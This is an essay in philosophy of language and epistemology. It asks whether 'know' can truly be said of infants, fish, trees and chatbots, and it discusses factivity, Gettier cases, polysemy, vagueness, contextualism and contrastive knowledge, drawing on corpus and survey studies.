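# What it means to say that an infant, an animal, a plant or a machine knows something

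## The verb "know" and four test sentences

A knowledge attribution is a statement that someone or something knows something, such as "the dog knows where the food is". Philosophers writing about knowledge mostly take their examples from human adults. Ordinary speakers apply "know" far more widely, to babies, pets, garden plants and computer programs, and often take the claim back when the conversation moves on. Some scholars explain this wavering by saying that "know" has several related meanings (polysemy), and others by saying that it has one meaning with no sharp boundary (vagueness). Contextualists hold that the truth of a knowledge attribution depends partly on the situation of the person who makes it.

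Four sentences bring the wavering out:

- An infant knows how to swim.
- A fish knows how to swim.
- A tree knows when spring has come.
- A machine knows a fact, for instance that Paris is the capital of France.

For each of them there is a conversation in which "yes" is the natural answer and another in which "no" is.

At a baby swimming class, an instructor lowers a five-month-old under the surface for a second, and the baby holds its breath and paddles. A grandfather asks whether the class taught the baby to do that. The mother answers that it didn't have to, because babies already know how to swim. A month later the family rents a holiday house with an unfenced pool. The owner asks whether everyone knows how to swim, and the mother says the baby doesn't.

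A child carrying a goldfish to a deep garden pond worries that it will drown. Her father reassures her that a fish knows how to swim. At the town pool, the manager needs a replacement instructor for the beginners' class and asks who in the building knows how to swim. A colleague points to the aquarium in the lobby. The manager might reply that the fish doesn't know how to swim, it just swims, and it couldn't explain a stroke to anybody.

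During a mild week in February, a neighbour worries that a gardener's apple tree will flower too soon and lose its blossom to frost. The gardener isn't worried and says the tree knows when spring has come. That evening, the gardener's young son asks whether the tree has been looking forward to spring. The gardener says no, a tree doesn't know anything about spring; it responds to the weather.

Two colleagues try out a small chatbot that runs offline on a phone. One of them says it knows that Paris is the capital of France but not who won last night's match. Later, the same colleague is checking a reference book, and a trainee cites the chatbot as the authority for a list of capitals. The colleague replies that the chatbot doesn't know any of that and only puts likely words together. Goddu, Noë and Thompson defend this denial of knowledge in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to two researchers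 who credit large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with a kind of knowledge. One of their objections is that the proposal treats these programs as agents when they are models.

The two answers in each pair are about the same baby, fish, tree or chatbot, and the speakers may agree about how it works. A critic may say that one of the answers uses "know" loosely, but the critic needs some account of knowing to decide which one.

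### What follows the verb

The four sentences differ in grammar, and philosophers usually sort knowledge by the words that come after the verb. "Know that", followed by a clause, expresses propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. "Know" with a question word, as in "know when" or "know where", is similar. Nagel and Wright (2017) explain in *The Psychology of Epistemic Judgement* that the thing known is the true answer to the question. This form is useful because it lets speakers credit others with knowledge they lack themselves. I can say that a tall man knows what is on the far side of a wall without knowing what is there myself. On this account, the tree sentence attributes knowledge of a fact (that spring has come), just as the machine sentence does.

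"Know" can also take a person or a place as its object, as in "I know Prague". French, Spanish and German have a separate verb for this sense (*connaître*, *conocer*, *kennen*), and none of the test sentences uses "know" in this way.

The last form, "know how to", expresses know-how. It contains a question word, as "know when" does, but having a correct answer to the question does not seem to be enough for know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example in which a swimming instructor points at someone in the water and tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes this, and it is true, so the learner has a correct answer to the question "How could I swim?" but might still be unable to swim. A goldfish can swim without having any answer to that question. Philosophers who hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge,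 a view called intellectualism, have to say what more the learner needs.

To find out how often people use each of these forms, Hansen, Porter and Francis, in *A Corpus Study of "Know"*, drew 500 random occurrences of the verb from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains more than 520 million words of speech, fiction, journalism and academic prose. They sorted the sample by hand because automatic methods did badly. Many speakers leave out the word "that", and a parsing program the researchers tried missed about 40% of the propositional uses.

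| Use | Example | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse marker | "It was, you know, awkward" | 32.8% |
| Propositional | "I know (that) it's sunny" | 22.6% |
| With a question word or "if", including "know how to" | "I know when the shop closes" | 20.2% |
| With a preposition | "known as", "know about" | 10.4% |
| Person, place or thing | "I know Prague" | 7.4% |
| Concealed question | "Kim knows the governor of California", meaning that Kim knows who the governor is | 3.6% |
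| Idiomatic or unclear | "for all I know" | 3.0% |

The largest group of uses attributes no knowledge to anyone. A speaker who says "you know" in mid-sentence is checking that the listener is following, and could drop the words without changing what the sentence claims. In a separate sample of 500 occurrences from transcribed speech, 254 were such markers, compared with 8 in academic writing. "Know" ranks sixth among verbs in the spoken part of the corpus, but between eleventh and fourteenth when the markers are excluded. This weakens a popular argument that the verb's frequency shows how much people care about knowledge, although many of the remaining uses are about knowledge.

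Hansen and colleagues counted "know how to" together with "know when" and "know who", so there is no separate figure for the form used in the infant and fish sentences. They also classified occurrences by what follows the verb, not by its subject, so the count does not show how often Americans say that a plant or a computer knows something. Grammar could not explain the reversals in any case, because the mother at the pool and the mother at the swimming class both say "know how to".

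### Knowing and truth

"Know" is factive, which means that "she knows that the meeting is off" can be true only if the meeting is off. "Believe" and "think" don't have this restriction. People sometimes credit others with knowing things that turn out to be false, but Nagel and Wright point out that anyone who does this has to withdraw the claim on discovering the mistake.

Speakers apply the same rule to trees and machines. If the apple tree flowers in a warm January and frost then kills the blossom, the gardener will stop saying that the tree knew when spring had come, and may say that the weather fooled it. A chatbot that names Lyon as the capital of France does not know what the capital is. The infant and fish sentences have no clause after the verb that could be true or false, but success plays a similar role in them. A creature that has only ever sunk is unlikely to know how to swim.

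Adding "not" to "know" normally leaves the assumption of truth in place. In one interview in the corpus, the Countess of Romanones recalls a blind date and says she did not know that the man was head of secret intelligence for Portugal and Spain. Listeners learn from this that he was. If she had said that she did not *think* he was, they would have gathered that she believed he was not. A speaker can therefore use "does not know" both to state a fact and to say that somebody was unaware of it.

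The philosopher Allan Hazlett offers one apparent exception: "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", said of the time before two Australian doctors traced ulcers to a bacterial infection. It sounds fine, and Hazlett concludes that the verb is not factive after all. A reader can also take it as spoken from the point of view of the people who were wrong. This makes little difference to the test sentences, since even Hazlett accepts that knowledge itself requires truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*.

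### A demanding definition and a broad one

Truth is not enough, because a lucky guess can be true. The traditional analysis of propositional knowledge adds two further conditions. A person knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. the person believes that P;
3. the person is justified in believing that P.

Philosophers have worded the conditions differently. Roderick Chisholm required adequate evidence for P, while A. J. Ayer required that the person be sure of P and have the right to be sure.

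Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and without realising it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted.

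The example assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Most philosophers accept both assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the analysis, but none has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists now doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all.

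Gettier's result does not support the claim that a fish or a tree knows something. It shows that meeting all three conditions is not enough for knowledge, but not that any of them can be dropped. Most epistemologists still hold that knowing something involves believing it, although a minority dispute this.

Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher of language and mind, defends a broad definition of knowledge in *Intellectualism and the objects of knowledge* (2012), on which to know is to have information and to be able to use it to guide action. A railway timetable contains information but cannot use it, and a passenger who can read but has never seen the timetable lacks the information. The definition does not mention justification. Because it ties knowledge to action, it conflicts with the view that factual knowledge is "behaviorally inert", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of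 Philosophy, and goes unused until its owner deliberately draws on it.

Ordinary talk does not show which definition is closer to everyday use. The philosopher Kent Bach has claimed that people who say that someone doesn't know something typically mean that the person lacks the information, by which Bach means a true belief. Hansen and colleagues checked 100 random denials of the form "did not know that". In 97 of them, the person seemed simply to lack the true belief, as the countess did. But anyone who lacks a true belief also lacks a justified true belief, so these cases fit the traditional analysis equally well. Distinguishing the two views requires an example in which a speaker grants that someone has a true belief but denies that the person knows, because the grounds are poor. The sample contained one possible example, from a piece of *Star Trek* fiction.

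For a human adult, the demanding and the broad definition usually lead to the same answer. A lifeguard who has read in the tide table that high water is at four meets both, because her belief is true and justified by the table, and she uses it to move the warning flags in time. The two definitions may also lead to the same answer about Smith. He would have formed the belief about the ten coins whatever was in his own pocket, so on a strict reading of "having information" he has none about the coins in his pocket, which are the ones that make his belief true.

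The definitions give different verdicts when the subject is not a human adult. When spring has come, the tree meets the truth condition. But it is hard to see what would count as the tree believing that spring has come, and harder to see what would count as its being sure, as Ayer requires. Its timing may be very reliable, but there is no evident belief for that reliability to justify. The broad definition is much easier for the tree to meet. Something in the tree varies with the season and controls the opening of its buds, so the tree knows that spring has come if opening buds counts as an action, but not if an action must be done on purpose.

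The chatbot's answer about Paris is also true. Whether the chatbot believes it depends on whether believing requires only storing something as true or also endorsing it and acting on it. Its training on human writing looks a little like learning from testimony, a standard source of justification, but only a believer can have a justified belief. As for the broad definition, the chatbot plainly uses what it has stored when it answers a question. But the objection by Goddu and colleagues applies fully here, since something that is not an agent has no actions to guide.

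Philosophers designed the traditional analysis for knowledge of facts, so we must restate the swimming sentences in terms of facts before applying it. Suppose that knowing how to swim means knowing that some particular way of moving is a way to swim. The fish would then need a justified belief about its own technique, and few people would say it has one. The broad definition applies without any restatement, because the fish registers the current and its own tilt and adjusts its fins to suit.

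The infant's case is less clear. Like the fish, it has no justified belief about technique, and under the broad definition the answer is "yes" only if whatever governs its paddling counts as information it can use to get through the water. The mother at the holiday house said "no" because her baby would drown. She was not applying the traditional analysis or thinking about the baby's beliefs and its grounds for them.

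## Whether "know" has more than one meaning

The mother at the swimming class said that babies know how to swim, and a month later she said that her baby didn't. One of these remarks seems to be false unless "know" contributes something different to each. If it does, both can be true, just as "it's cold here" said in the cellar and "it's warm here" said in the kitchen can both be true. Philosophers and linguists have five main explanations for this kind of shift.

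The simplest way for a word to have more than one meaning is homonymy, in which two unrelated meanings share a form by accident, as with a river bank and a bank that lends money. "Know" is unlikely to be a homonym, because the father at the pond and the manager at the pool use it in obviously connected ways. If it were one, they would be talking about different things, and both would be right.

A polysemous word has related meanings, as "crane" does when it refers to a long-necked bird or a machine with a similar outline. If "know" is polysemous, the fish knows how to swim in a sense that requires only being able to do it, but not in a sense that also requires, say, being able to explain it, so both answers are again true. Both senses are part of the language and don't depend on the occasion, so the father could have used the stricter one beside the pond.

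"I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, although "I" has a single meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking". If "know" is context-sensitive in the same way, it has one meaning, but details such as how much a knower must be able to do depend on the conversation. Contextualists defend a view of this sort, mostly with human knowers in mind. It implies that what counts as knowing should vary between conversations about people too. For example, "She knows how to swim" might be true of a holidaymaker who can just manage two widths of the pool when said in a chat on the beach, but false when said in an interview for a job as a swimming instructor.

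A vague word has unclear cases. A man slightly above average height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and speakers may call him either. If the baby, the fish, the tree and the chatbot are all unclear cases of knowing, it isn't a mistake to say that they know something or to say that they don't. But people usually hesitate over unclear cases, and the father and the manager don't hesitate.

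Finally, one of the answers may not be literal. A driver who says that the car doesn't want to start isn't crediting it with desires, and the gardener may be talking about the apple tree in the same way. If so, the "yes" is strictly false. A denial can also be non-literal. A customer who says "that's not coffee" about a weak cup knows that it is coffee, and the manager's "it doesn't know how to swim, it just swims" may be the same kind of exaggeration.

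Linguists have tests for telling such explanations apart. If "know" behaved exactly as each explanation implies, the results would be these:

| Explanation | Other languages | "The fish and the coach both know how to swim" | "It knows how to swim and it doesn't" | The speaker, when pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonymy | Unrelated words | Sounds like a pun | Can be true | Keeps both claims and tells the meanings apart |
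| Polysemy | Sometimes separate words | May sound like a pun | Can be true | Keeps both claims and tells the meanings apart |
| Context-sensitivity | One word | Sounds normal | Contradictory, unless the context changes halfway | Stands by the earlier remark but won't repeat it |
| Vagueness | One word | Sounds normal | Acceptable for unclear cases | May go either way |
| Non-literal use | Depends on the figure of speech | Odd if only one half is literal | Can be true | Withdraws the figurative claim |

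### Separate words in other languages

In one paragraph of *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), the American philosopher Jason Stanley dismisses the idea that "know" is ambiguous. He argues that to show a word is ambiguous, one must find languages that use different words for its different meanings. It is quite unlikely that any language has one word for "know" inside the epistemology classroom and another outside it, so he concludes that there is "not much to be said" for the idea.

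The demand makes sense for homonyms. English happens to use "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river, and it would be a strange coincidence if every other language also used one word for both. French has *banque* and *rive*. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar reason in 1977, writing that we would expect an ambiguity to show up as "separate and unrelated words in some other languages".

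Mark Satta's *A Linguistic Grounding for a Polysemy Theory of 'Knows'* gives two replies. One is that Descartes's Latin already meets the demand. Descartes usually reserves *scientia* for knowledge that no doubt can shake, and uses *cognitio* for judgements certain enough for everyday life but still open to question by a determined sceptic. "Knowledge" is a good English translation of both. These meanings are close to the two that Stanley thought no language would separate.

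Two words in another language don't always show that the matching English word has two meanings. Latin has one word for a father's brother (*patruus*) and another for a mother's brother (*avunculus*), but "uncle" has a single general meaning that covers both. "Knowledge" may cover *scientia* and *cognitio* in the same way. And Descartes uses both Latin words to grade how certain a human thinker is, so they don't supply one sense in which a goldfish knows how to swim and another in which it doesn't. German speakers say that someone *kann* ("can") swim, where French speakers use *savoir*, their verb for knowing facts. This difference doesn't separate the father's claim from the manager's either, because both are about know-how.

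Satta's other reply is that closely related meanings often share a single word in other languages too, because whatever led an English word to gain a second meaning may have done the same to its foreign counterparts. "Newspaper" can mean a printed copy or the company that produces it, and so can the German *Zeitung* and the French *journal*. Looking for separate words in those two languages would miss an ambiguity that nobody disputes. This reply is the more convincing of the two. It answers Stanley's objection but gives no positive reason to think that "know" is polysemous.

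The people who run the test can also make mistakes. Stich and Mizumoto (2018), in *Manifesto*, warn that English-speaking scholars often frame their hypotheses in English-specific terms without noticing. A researcher who finds one verb for "know" in a bilingual dictionary may conclude that the two verbs mean the same thing, even though the foreign verb covers a different range of cases.

### Joining two uses in one sentence

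"The feathers are light" and "the colours are light" are both fine, but "the feathers and the colours are light" sounds like a pun, because "light" has to mean "not heavy" and "not dark" at once. "We know our neighbours and that 2 + 2 = 4" has the same effect. But this only confirms that knowing a person differs from knowing a fact, which is not in dispute.

Satta also wants to show that "know that" itself has several senses, but the test gives much weaker evidence for this. Satta imagines a philosopher who thinks that her own existence is beyond all possible doubt, and that she knows she has hands even though she can't rule out every way of being wrong about them. She says, "I know I exist and have hands." Satta hears a pun in this sentence but guesses that some readers won't.

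"The fish and the coach both know how to swim" and "the chatbot and the trainee both know that Paris is the capital of France" sound ordinary. "The tree and the gardener both know that spring has come" sounds more whimsical. At face value, this suggests that "know" applies literally to the fish and the chatbot, with the same meaning it has for the coach and the trainee, but only figuratively to the tree.

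But a sentence can sound natural even when a word in it is used with two meanings. In *Knowledge, the concept KNOW, and the word know* (2024), Dudley and Vogel give the example "Seattle is friendly, and it is rainy", which sounds normal although the people are friendly and the place is rainy. The senses of "know" may also be nested, so that anyone who knows something in the stricter sense also knows it in the looser one. A coach who can explain the front crawl can normally swim it too, so a listener can take "know how to swim" in the looser sense for both the coach and the fish.

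An odd sentence can also mislead. "The new instructor knows how to swim, and so does the fish" is a joke, but so is "The new instructor is at home in the water, and so is the fish", which doesn't contain "know". Both are funny because they compare an instructor to a fish, so the first doesn't show that "know" has two meanings.

### Asserting and denying at once

"That bank isn't a bank" looks like a contradiction, but it is true if the first "bank" means a riverside and the second means a financial institution. Satta's examples with common verbs include "She made the basket but she didn't make the basket", said of a basketball player who scored with a shot but has never woven a basket. "It knows how to swim and it doesn't", said of a goldfish, would puzzle most listeners at first. The speaker could easily clear it up by adding that the fish swims well but couldn't tell anyone how.

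That counts as a pass, but words with one meaning can pass too. We can say of a man of middling height that he is tall and he isn't, or of a childish adult that he is a child and he isn't. Someone pointing in two directions can say, "He was over there, but not over there." Satta excludes this last case by treating the way "there" depends on context as part of the structure of the sentence, so that the test catches only words that vary for some other reason. This is reasonable for "there" but doesn't help with "know", because whether "know" depends on context is one of the things the test was supposed to settle.

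People do say things like "I know it, but I don't KNOW it". According to Stanton (2024), the contextualist Keith DeRose takes the stressed word as a sign that the speaker is raising the standards for knowing. A defender of polysemy can just as well take it as a switch to a stricter sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* traces one strand of contextualism itself to an earlier proposal that "know" has a strong, philosophical sense and a weak one.

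Failing the test also proves little because, as Satta points out, two senses of a verb may never take the same object. Nobody can know that 2 + 2 = 4 in the way that one knows a neighbour, so no sentence could affirm one sense and deny the other of the same object.

### Pressing the speaker

If somebody asks the gardener whether the tree really knows, he will probably say no. The father at the pond may well insist that the fish really knows, and tell the questioner to watch it. The colleague with the chatbot might give either answer. If people generally answered like this, it would be some evidence that they mean the tree sentence figuratively and the fish sentence literally.

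However, asking whether something is *really* so may change what is at issue. Someone who says the fridge is empty will admit, when asked whether it is *really* empty, that there is a jar of mustard in it. This doesn't show that "empty" was a metaphor. People also give up good claims when questioned. A woman who knows her car is in the car park may say "I suppose I don't know" when a friend asks how she can be sure nobody has just stolen it.

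Speakers are also bad at noticing when they switch from one sense of a word to another. In *Semantic Blindness and Error Theorizing for the Ambiguity Theory of 'Knows'*, Satta imagines two people discussing a report that a lion has escaped from the zoo. One read it in the newspaper, meaning the paper object. The other replies that the newspaper has printed a retraction, meaning the company. They switch senses without effort and might need a moment's thought to agree that "newspaper" has two.

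With "know", the moment's thought often doesn't help. Most people feel that the word has one meaning, and many still feel so after careful reflection. Satta treats this as a weakness of the polysemy theory and offers three reasons why the intuition might be wrong:

- New senses can develop slowly, so some of those of "know" may be recent or half-formed.
- Some speakers may have only one of the senses. Before studying philosophy, Satta thought it obvious that knowing something requires evidence that could not be wrong, and some of Satta's students think so too, while others find the opposite obvious.
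- Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century looking for a single definition of knowledge and disliked appeals to ambiguity.

These points explain how people could overlook an ambiguity in "know", but they don't show that there is one. Satta's argument for an ambiguity is based on how common the verb is. Oxford's figures rank "know" as the eighth most common English verb, and most of the top 25, such as "make", "call" and "say", have several senses. One dictionary lists 29 senses of "run". Satta thinks that common verbs have to be flexible because speakers use them for so many purposes, and sees no reason why "know" should be an exception.

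This is a fair argument that "know" has more than one sense of some kind. But "know" has plenty of variety even if "know that" and "know how" have only one sense each, since people also know their neighbours and use "you know" as a filler in conversation. Satta replies that "know that" serves several purposes by itself, and that several purposes tend to produce several senses. However, a word can serve several purposes with a single sense: "water" means the same to a firefighter and to a thirsty child. And the senses Satta has in mind differ in how good a person's evidence must be, so a defender of polysemy would need further senses to explain the verdicts about fish and trees.

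### One vague meaning

In *Attributing Knowledge* (2020), Jody Azzouni holds that "know" has a single, vague meaning that stays the same in every conversation and for every kind of knower. On this view, the word is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, and it applies to knowers who can make mistakes. Whether it applies depends only on the knower's access to the truth, not on what is at stake for the knower or the speaker. Azzouni also calls the word "criterion transcendent", which means roughly that the rules of thumb people use for recognising knowledge don't settle what counts as knowledge.

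In Azzouni's view, knowing doesn't require belief, and the other traditional requirements, such as justification, hold only in special cases. With so few conditions, people can correctly apply the word "know" to human adults who reflect on their own thinking, to animals that do so little or not at all, and to drones and robots that aren't conscious. The publisher's description of Azzouni's book adds babies, great apes, orcas, bees and driverless cars.

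Part of the evidence is how easily people say that animals know things. In *Use and Mention with Respect to "Know", "Believe", "Evidence", "Justification", "Hypothesis", and So On*, Azzouni (2025) describes a guest who sees a cat called Gravy scratching at a cabinet. The host explains that Gravy knows the cat food is in there. The host can add that Gravy has no idea what a cabinet is, and the first remark is still true. Parents talk about small children in the same way. Azzouni concludes that "knows that" relates the cat to a fact in the world, and that the speaker uses the words after "that" to pick out the fact. The cat doesn't need those words or the concepts behind them.

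Azzouni also says that "know" exists in all natural languages with the same properties, which would explain why translation reveals no separate words. Satta thinks "know" is ambiguous, although Azzouni writes in the article that nobody now does. Satta cites several other philosophers who have taken similar positions, including Baron Reed, who compared "know" to colour words in 2013.

A theory that attributes knowledge this widely can easily explain the "yes" in each pair of answers. The "no" is harder to explain, and Azzouni's work suggests several explanations. One is that the speaker is sometimes denying something other than what the "yes" affirmed. The gardener who tells his son that a tree doesn't know anything about spring may mean that it has no idea what spring is, as Gravy has no idea what a cabinet is. That would not contradict his earlier remark, although Azzouni's examples are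 animals and devices, not plants.

Sometimes the speaker has applied a special requirement too widely. The manager can reasonably expect a swimming instructor to explain a stroke, but on Azzouni's view is wrong to make this a condition for knowing how to swim. The manager could just as naturally have said, "Very funny, but it can't teach," rejecting the fish for the job while granting that it knows how to swim. This supports Azzouni's view.

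Speakers may also be wrong to withdraw a claim to know something. Azzouni (2025), in *Challenging Knowledge*, criticises people who do so because of a possibility that they know is too remote to take seriously. This criticism applies to the woman with the parked car, but not to the colleague who denies that the chatbot knows any capitals. Nobody has raised a remote possibility in the colleague's case, and the colleague's reason is that the program only puts likely words together, which the colleague could equally have said when claiming that it knew about Paris.

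The baby example is less of a problem than it seems, because the mother would still give two different answers without the word "know". She would say at the swimming class that her baby can swim, and at the holiday house that it can't, because the standard for what counts as swimming has changed. This case doesn't depend on whether any of the five explanations is right about "know". The fish example is different, because "it can swim" is true both in the pond and in the lobby.

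Vagueness helps Azzouni less than one might expect. If the fish were an unclear case, the manager's "no" would be as acceptable as the father's "yes". But Azzouni says that people are right to apply "know" to bees and drones, and if a bee clearly knows where the flowers are, it is hard to see why a fish should be an unclear case of knowing how to swim. The more clearly animals and devices know things, the less vagueness can excuse denying it, and the denials have to be mistakes or loose talk. That view is possible, but anyone who holds it needs a reason to trust ordinary speakers when they say that a machine knows something and overrule them when they say that it doesn't. Azzouni warns against taking ordinary usage at face value, but the warning applies to the "yes" answers too.

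The philosopher John Hawthorne describes a case in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria. Five of the books give the wrong answer, and one gives Vienna. When Hawthorne asks which child knows the capital, people tend to choose the one who read "Vienna", although that child was only lucky. Azzouni cites this as a sign of how freely people attribute knowledge.

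Ram Neta (2026), in *What Are We Doing When We Are Doing Epistemology?*, replies by changing the case one feature at a time. When the books instead contain accusations that the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un committed various crimes, the inclination to say that the lucky child knows weakens slightly. It weakens further when crumpled, handwritten notes replace the books. When the question changes from "Which of them knows?" to "Do any of them know?", "no" becomes the more natural answer. Finally, Neta replaces the children with adults who work in the foreign service, and thinks an onlooker should clearly say "no".

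These are Neta's own judgements, not experimental results. If they are typical, the verdict changes gradually, as expected of a vague word, but a defender of polysemy could say that each change makes the stricter sense a little more likely. The change of question is the most useful part because "Which of them knows?" already suggests that somebody does. Some of the "yes" answers that support Azzouni may be due more to the wording of a question than to the meaning of "know".

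### The word and the concept

Dudley and Vogel warn against moving freely between what "know" means and what people think when they use it, as the argument has done so far. They distinguish the word "know", the concept people use when they think of someone as knowing something, and knowledge itself, the state a knower is in. Evidence about one of these is evidence about another only with further assumptions, which researchers seldom state.

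Suppose careful experiments show that people's judgments about who knows what change with the situation. According to Dudley and Vogel, this could mean that the word "know" is context-sensitive, that the concept is, or that the state of knowing is. English could also have several words that all sound like "know", or one word with one meaning that gives access to several concepts, with the situation influencing which of them comes to mind.

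The last possibility matters for the dispute between Satta and Azzouni. "Know" could have a single entry in a speaker's mental dictionary, as Azzouni's view requires, while the father thinks of the fish with one concept and the manager thinks of job applicants with another. Both would feel that the word had only one meaning, despite thinking different things. Dudley and Vogel think "Seattle" shows how one word can bring two concepts into a single sentence, but they don't argue that "know" works like this.

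Studies of children show that a child can understand that other people know things without having mastered the word "know". In a 1988 experiment, Wimmer and colleagues let one child look into a box and asked another child, "Does Anne know what is in the box or does she not know?" Most four-year-olds correctly said "yes", while three-year-olds said "no". The "no" is weak evidence that the younger children couldn't yet think of other people as knowing things, because it is an unclear answer to a question with two halves, and some three-year-olds haven't mastered the verb. Three-year-olds succeeded when Pratt and Bryant asked a different question in 1990.

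Adults may show a similar effect. Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that people were quicker to judge sentences with "knows" than sentences with "thinks", and concluded that recognising knowledge is more basic than recognising belief. Dudley and Vogel suggest that "thinks" may instead take longer to interpret. "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune" can report what Mira believes or be a cautious way of saying that the planet is Neptune. In a 2020 study by Adam Bricker, people judged pictures instead of sentences, and they were not quicker to judge knowledge than belief.

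## How the speaker's purpose and standards change the verdict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual version of contextualism keeps most of the requirements for knowledge fixed. "S knows that p" is true only if p is true, S believes p, and S is in a strong position to tell whether p is true. How strong that position must be depends on the person saying that S knows, who may be worried about mistakes S never considered. The standard can therefore change while S and S's evidence stay the same.

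The American philosopher David Lewis stated a well-known version in 1996. Slightly reworded, his rule is:

"S knows that p" is true in a context if and only if S's evidence rules out every alternative to p that is relevant in that context.

An alternative is any possibility in which p is false, and it is relevant unless the speakers are properly ignoring it. The word "everyone" has the same kind of limit, so a host can truly say "everyone has arrived" when only the guests have. Lewis gave several rules about what speakers may properly ignore. One of them, the Rule of Attention, says that an alternative becomes relevant as soon as the speakers attend to it, because they are then no longer ignoring it.

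### Zebras, antelopes and painted mules

In *Skepticism and Contextualism*, Blome-Tillmann imagines a teacher, Jones, who tells her class at the zoo that the animals in a pen are zebras. A pupil, Tom, asks whether they might be antelopes. Jones explains the difference, and Tom assures the others that she knows the animals are zebras. She can see that they are horse-like with black and white stripes, can tell such animals from antelopes, and has read the sign on the pen. Her evidence rules out antelopes, so what Tom says is true.

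At the same moment, a would-be artist called Bill is telling his partner Kate about a plan to paint white stripes on mules and put them in the zebra pen. Kate says that Jones doesn't know the animals are zebras. A well-painted mule would look the same to Jones, and the sign would still read "Zebra Pen". Her evidence doesn't rule out painted mules, so what Kate says is also true. The two remarks don't conflict, because the standard for knowing is higher in Kate's conversation than in Tom's.

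If Jones had watched a keeper scrub the animals that morning without the stripes coming off, she would meet Kate's standard too. A sceptic could then raise the standard again by asking how Jones can tell that she isn't a brain in a vat that only thinks it is at a zoo. Nothing she sees or remembers could rule this out, since the brain would have the same experiences. So "Jones knows the animals are zebras" is false in a conversation with the sceptic, but still true when Tom says it to his classmates.

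Many people find it odd that a far-fetched question could have this effect. The philosopher Palle Yourgrau objected that contextualism allows a visitor to say, "I did know it was a zebra, but after your question I no longer know." DeRose replies that once someone has mentioned painted mules, the visitor should admit to not knowing, and may add only that the words "I know it's a zebra" were true earlier. Blome-Tillmann proposes replacing the Rule of Attention with a weaker rule, on which an alternative becomes relevant if it fits with what the speakers are taking for granted. Under this rule, Tom could dismiss the story about the mules and keep saying that Jones knows.

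### Knowing one thing rather than another

"Jane prefers vanilla" may be true if the other flavour is strawberry and false if it is chocolate. Contrastivists think that knowledge also depends on the alternative, so that a person always knows that p *rather than* q, even when the speaker leaves q to be understood from the conversation. On this view, Jones knows that the animals are zebras rather than antelopes, but not that they are zebras rather than painted mules.

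*Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* (Schaffer and Knobe, 2012) reports four experiments, run in a Canberra shopping mall, that tested whether ordinary people follow this pattern. Three used a story about Peter, who broke into a jewellery shop, forced open a safe and stole the rubies inside. Mary, a detective, has heard that there was a theft, has found Peter's fingerprints on the safe and has seen him on video forcing it open, but has no other information. She can therefore rule out that someone else was the thief, but not that Peter stole something other than rubies. Each participant read one version and rated a sentence about Mary from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

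| What differed | Version with higher agreement | Version with lower agreement | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast in the sentence | Mary knows that Peter "rather than anyone else" stole the rubies: 4.6 | Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies "rather than anything else": 3.1 | 100 |
| The question word | Mary knows who stole the rubies: 4.91 | Mary knows what Peter stole: 2.62 | 200 |
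| What everyone in the story is asking | Who stole the rubies?: 5.24 | What did Peter steal?: 2.97 | 200 |

In the last of these experiments, all participants rated the same sentence, a reporter's claim that "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies". Only the question under discussion differed, and changing it moved the average rating from agreement to disagreement. This is the kind of change contextualists expect.

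However, people may simply have read carelessly. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Similarly, a reader wondering who the thief was may skim over "the rubies" and agree with a false sentence. Schaffer and Knobe accept that people skim, but argue that this can't explain their remaining experiment, which has no detail like "the rubies" to overlook. In it, Hannah says that her bank opens on Saturdays, because she was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. Her companion Sarah either agrees or replies that banks change their hours, that her brother Leon once got into trouble this way, and that Hannah should imagine finding the door locked. The 200 participants were to suppose that Hannah stayed just as confident. Their average agreement that she knew the bank would be open was 5.54 without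 the anecdote and 3.05 with it.

The anecdote seems to matter. In an earlier study by Wesley Buckwalter, a character only pointed out that banks can change their hours, and average agreement was 3.64 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 when nobody mentioned it. Schaffer and Knobe conclude that just mentioning a possibility isn't vivid enough to make people take it seriously. If so, the Rule of Attention misdescribes ordinary speakers, and Blome-Tillmann's weaker rule is closer to what they do.

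The contrastive view gives clear results for a tree, if we set aside whether a tree can know anything. Suppose an apple tree opens its buds after any warm week. It can distinguish spring from hard winter, so it knows that spring has come rather than that it is still freezing. But it would also open its buds after a warm week in January, so it doesn't know that spring has come rather than that January is mild. A tree that also needs a long period of cold before it responds to warmth might know both.

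To apply the contrastive theory to the fish, we first need a contrast. Beside the pond, the child fears that the goldfish will drown, so the father might mean that it knows how to swim rather than only how to thrash about and sink. The manager at the pool, who says that the fish doesn't know how to swim, it just swims, is contrasting *knowing* how to do something with merely doing it. The theory can't explain the manager's denial because it allows for alternatives to what someone knows, but not for alternatives to knowing.

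### When more is at stake

DeRose used the bank story to argue that the standard for knowing rises when a mistake would have serious consequences. On a Friday, a man says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In another version, a large cheque will bounce if he is wrong, and when his wife points out that banks change their hours, he says he doesn't know. DeRose expected almost everyone to find both remarks reasonable.

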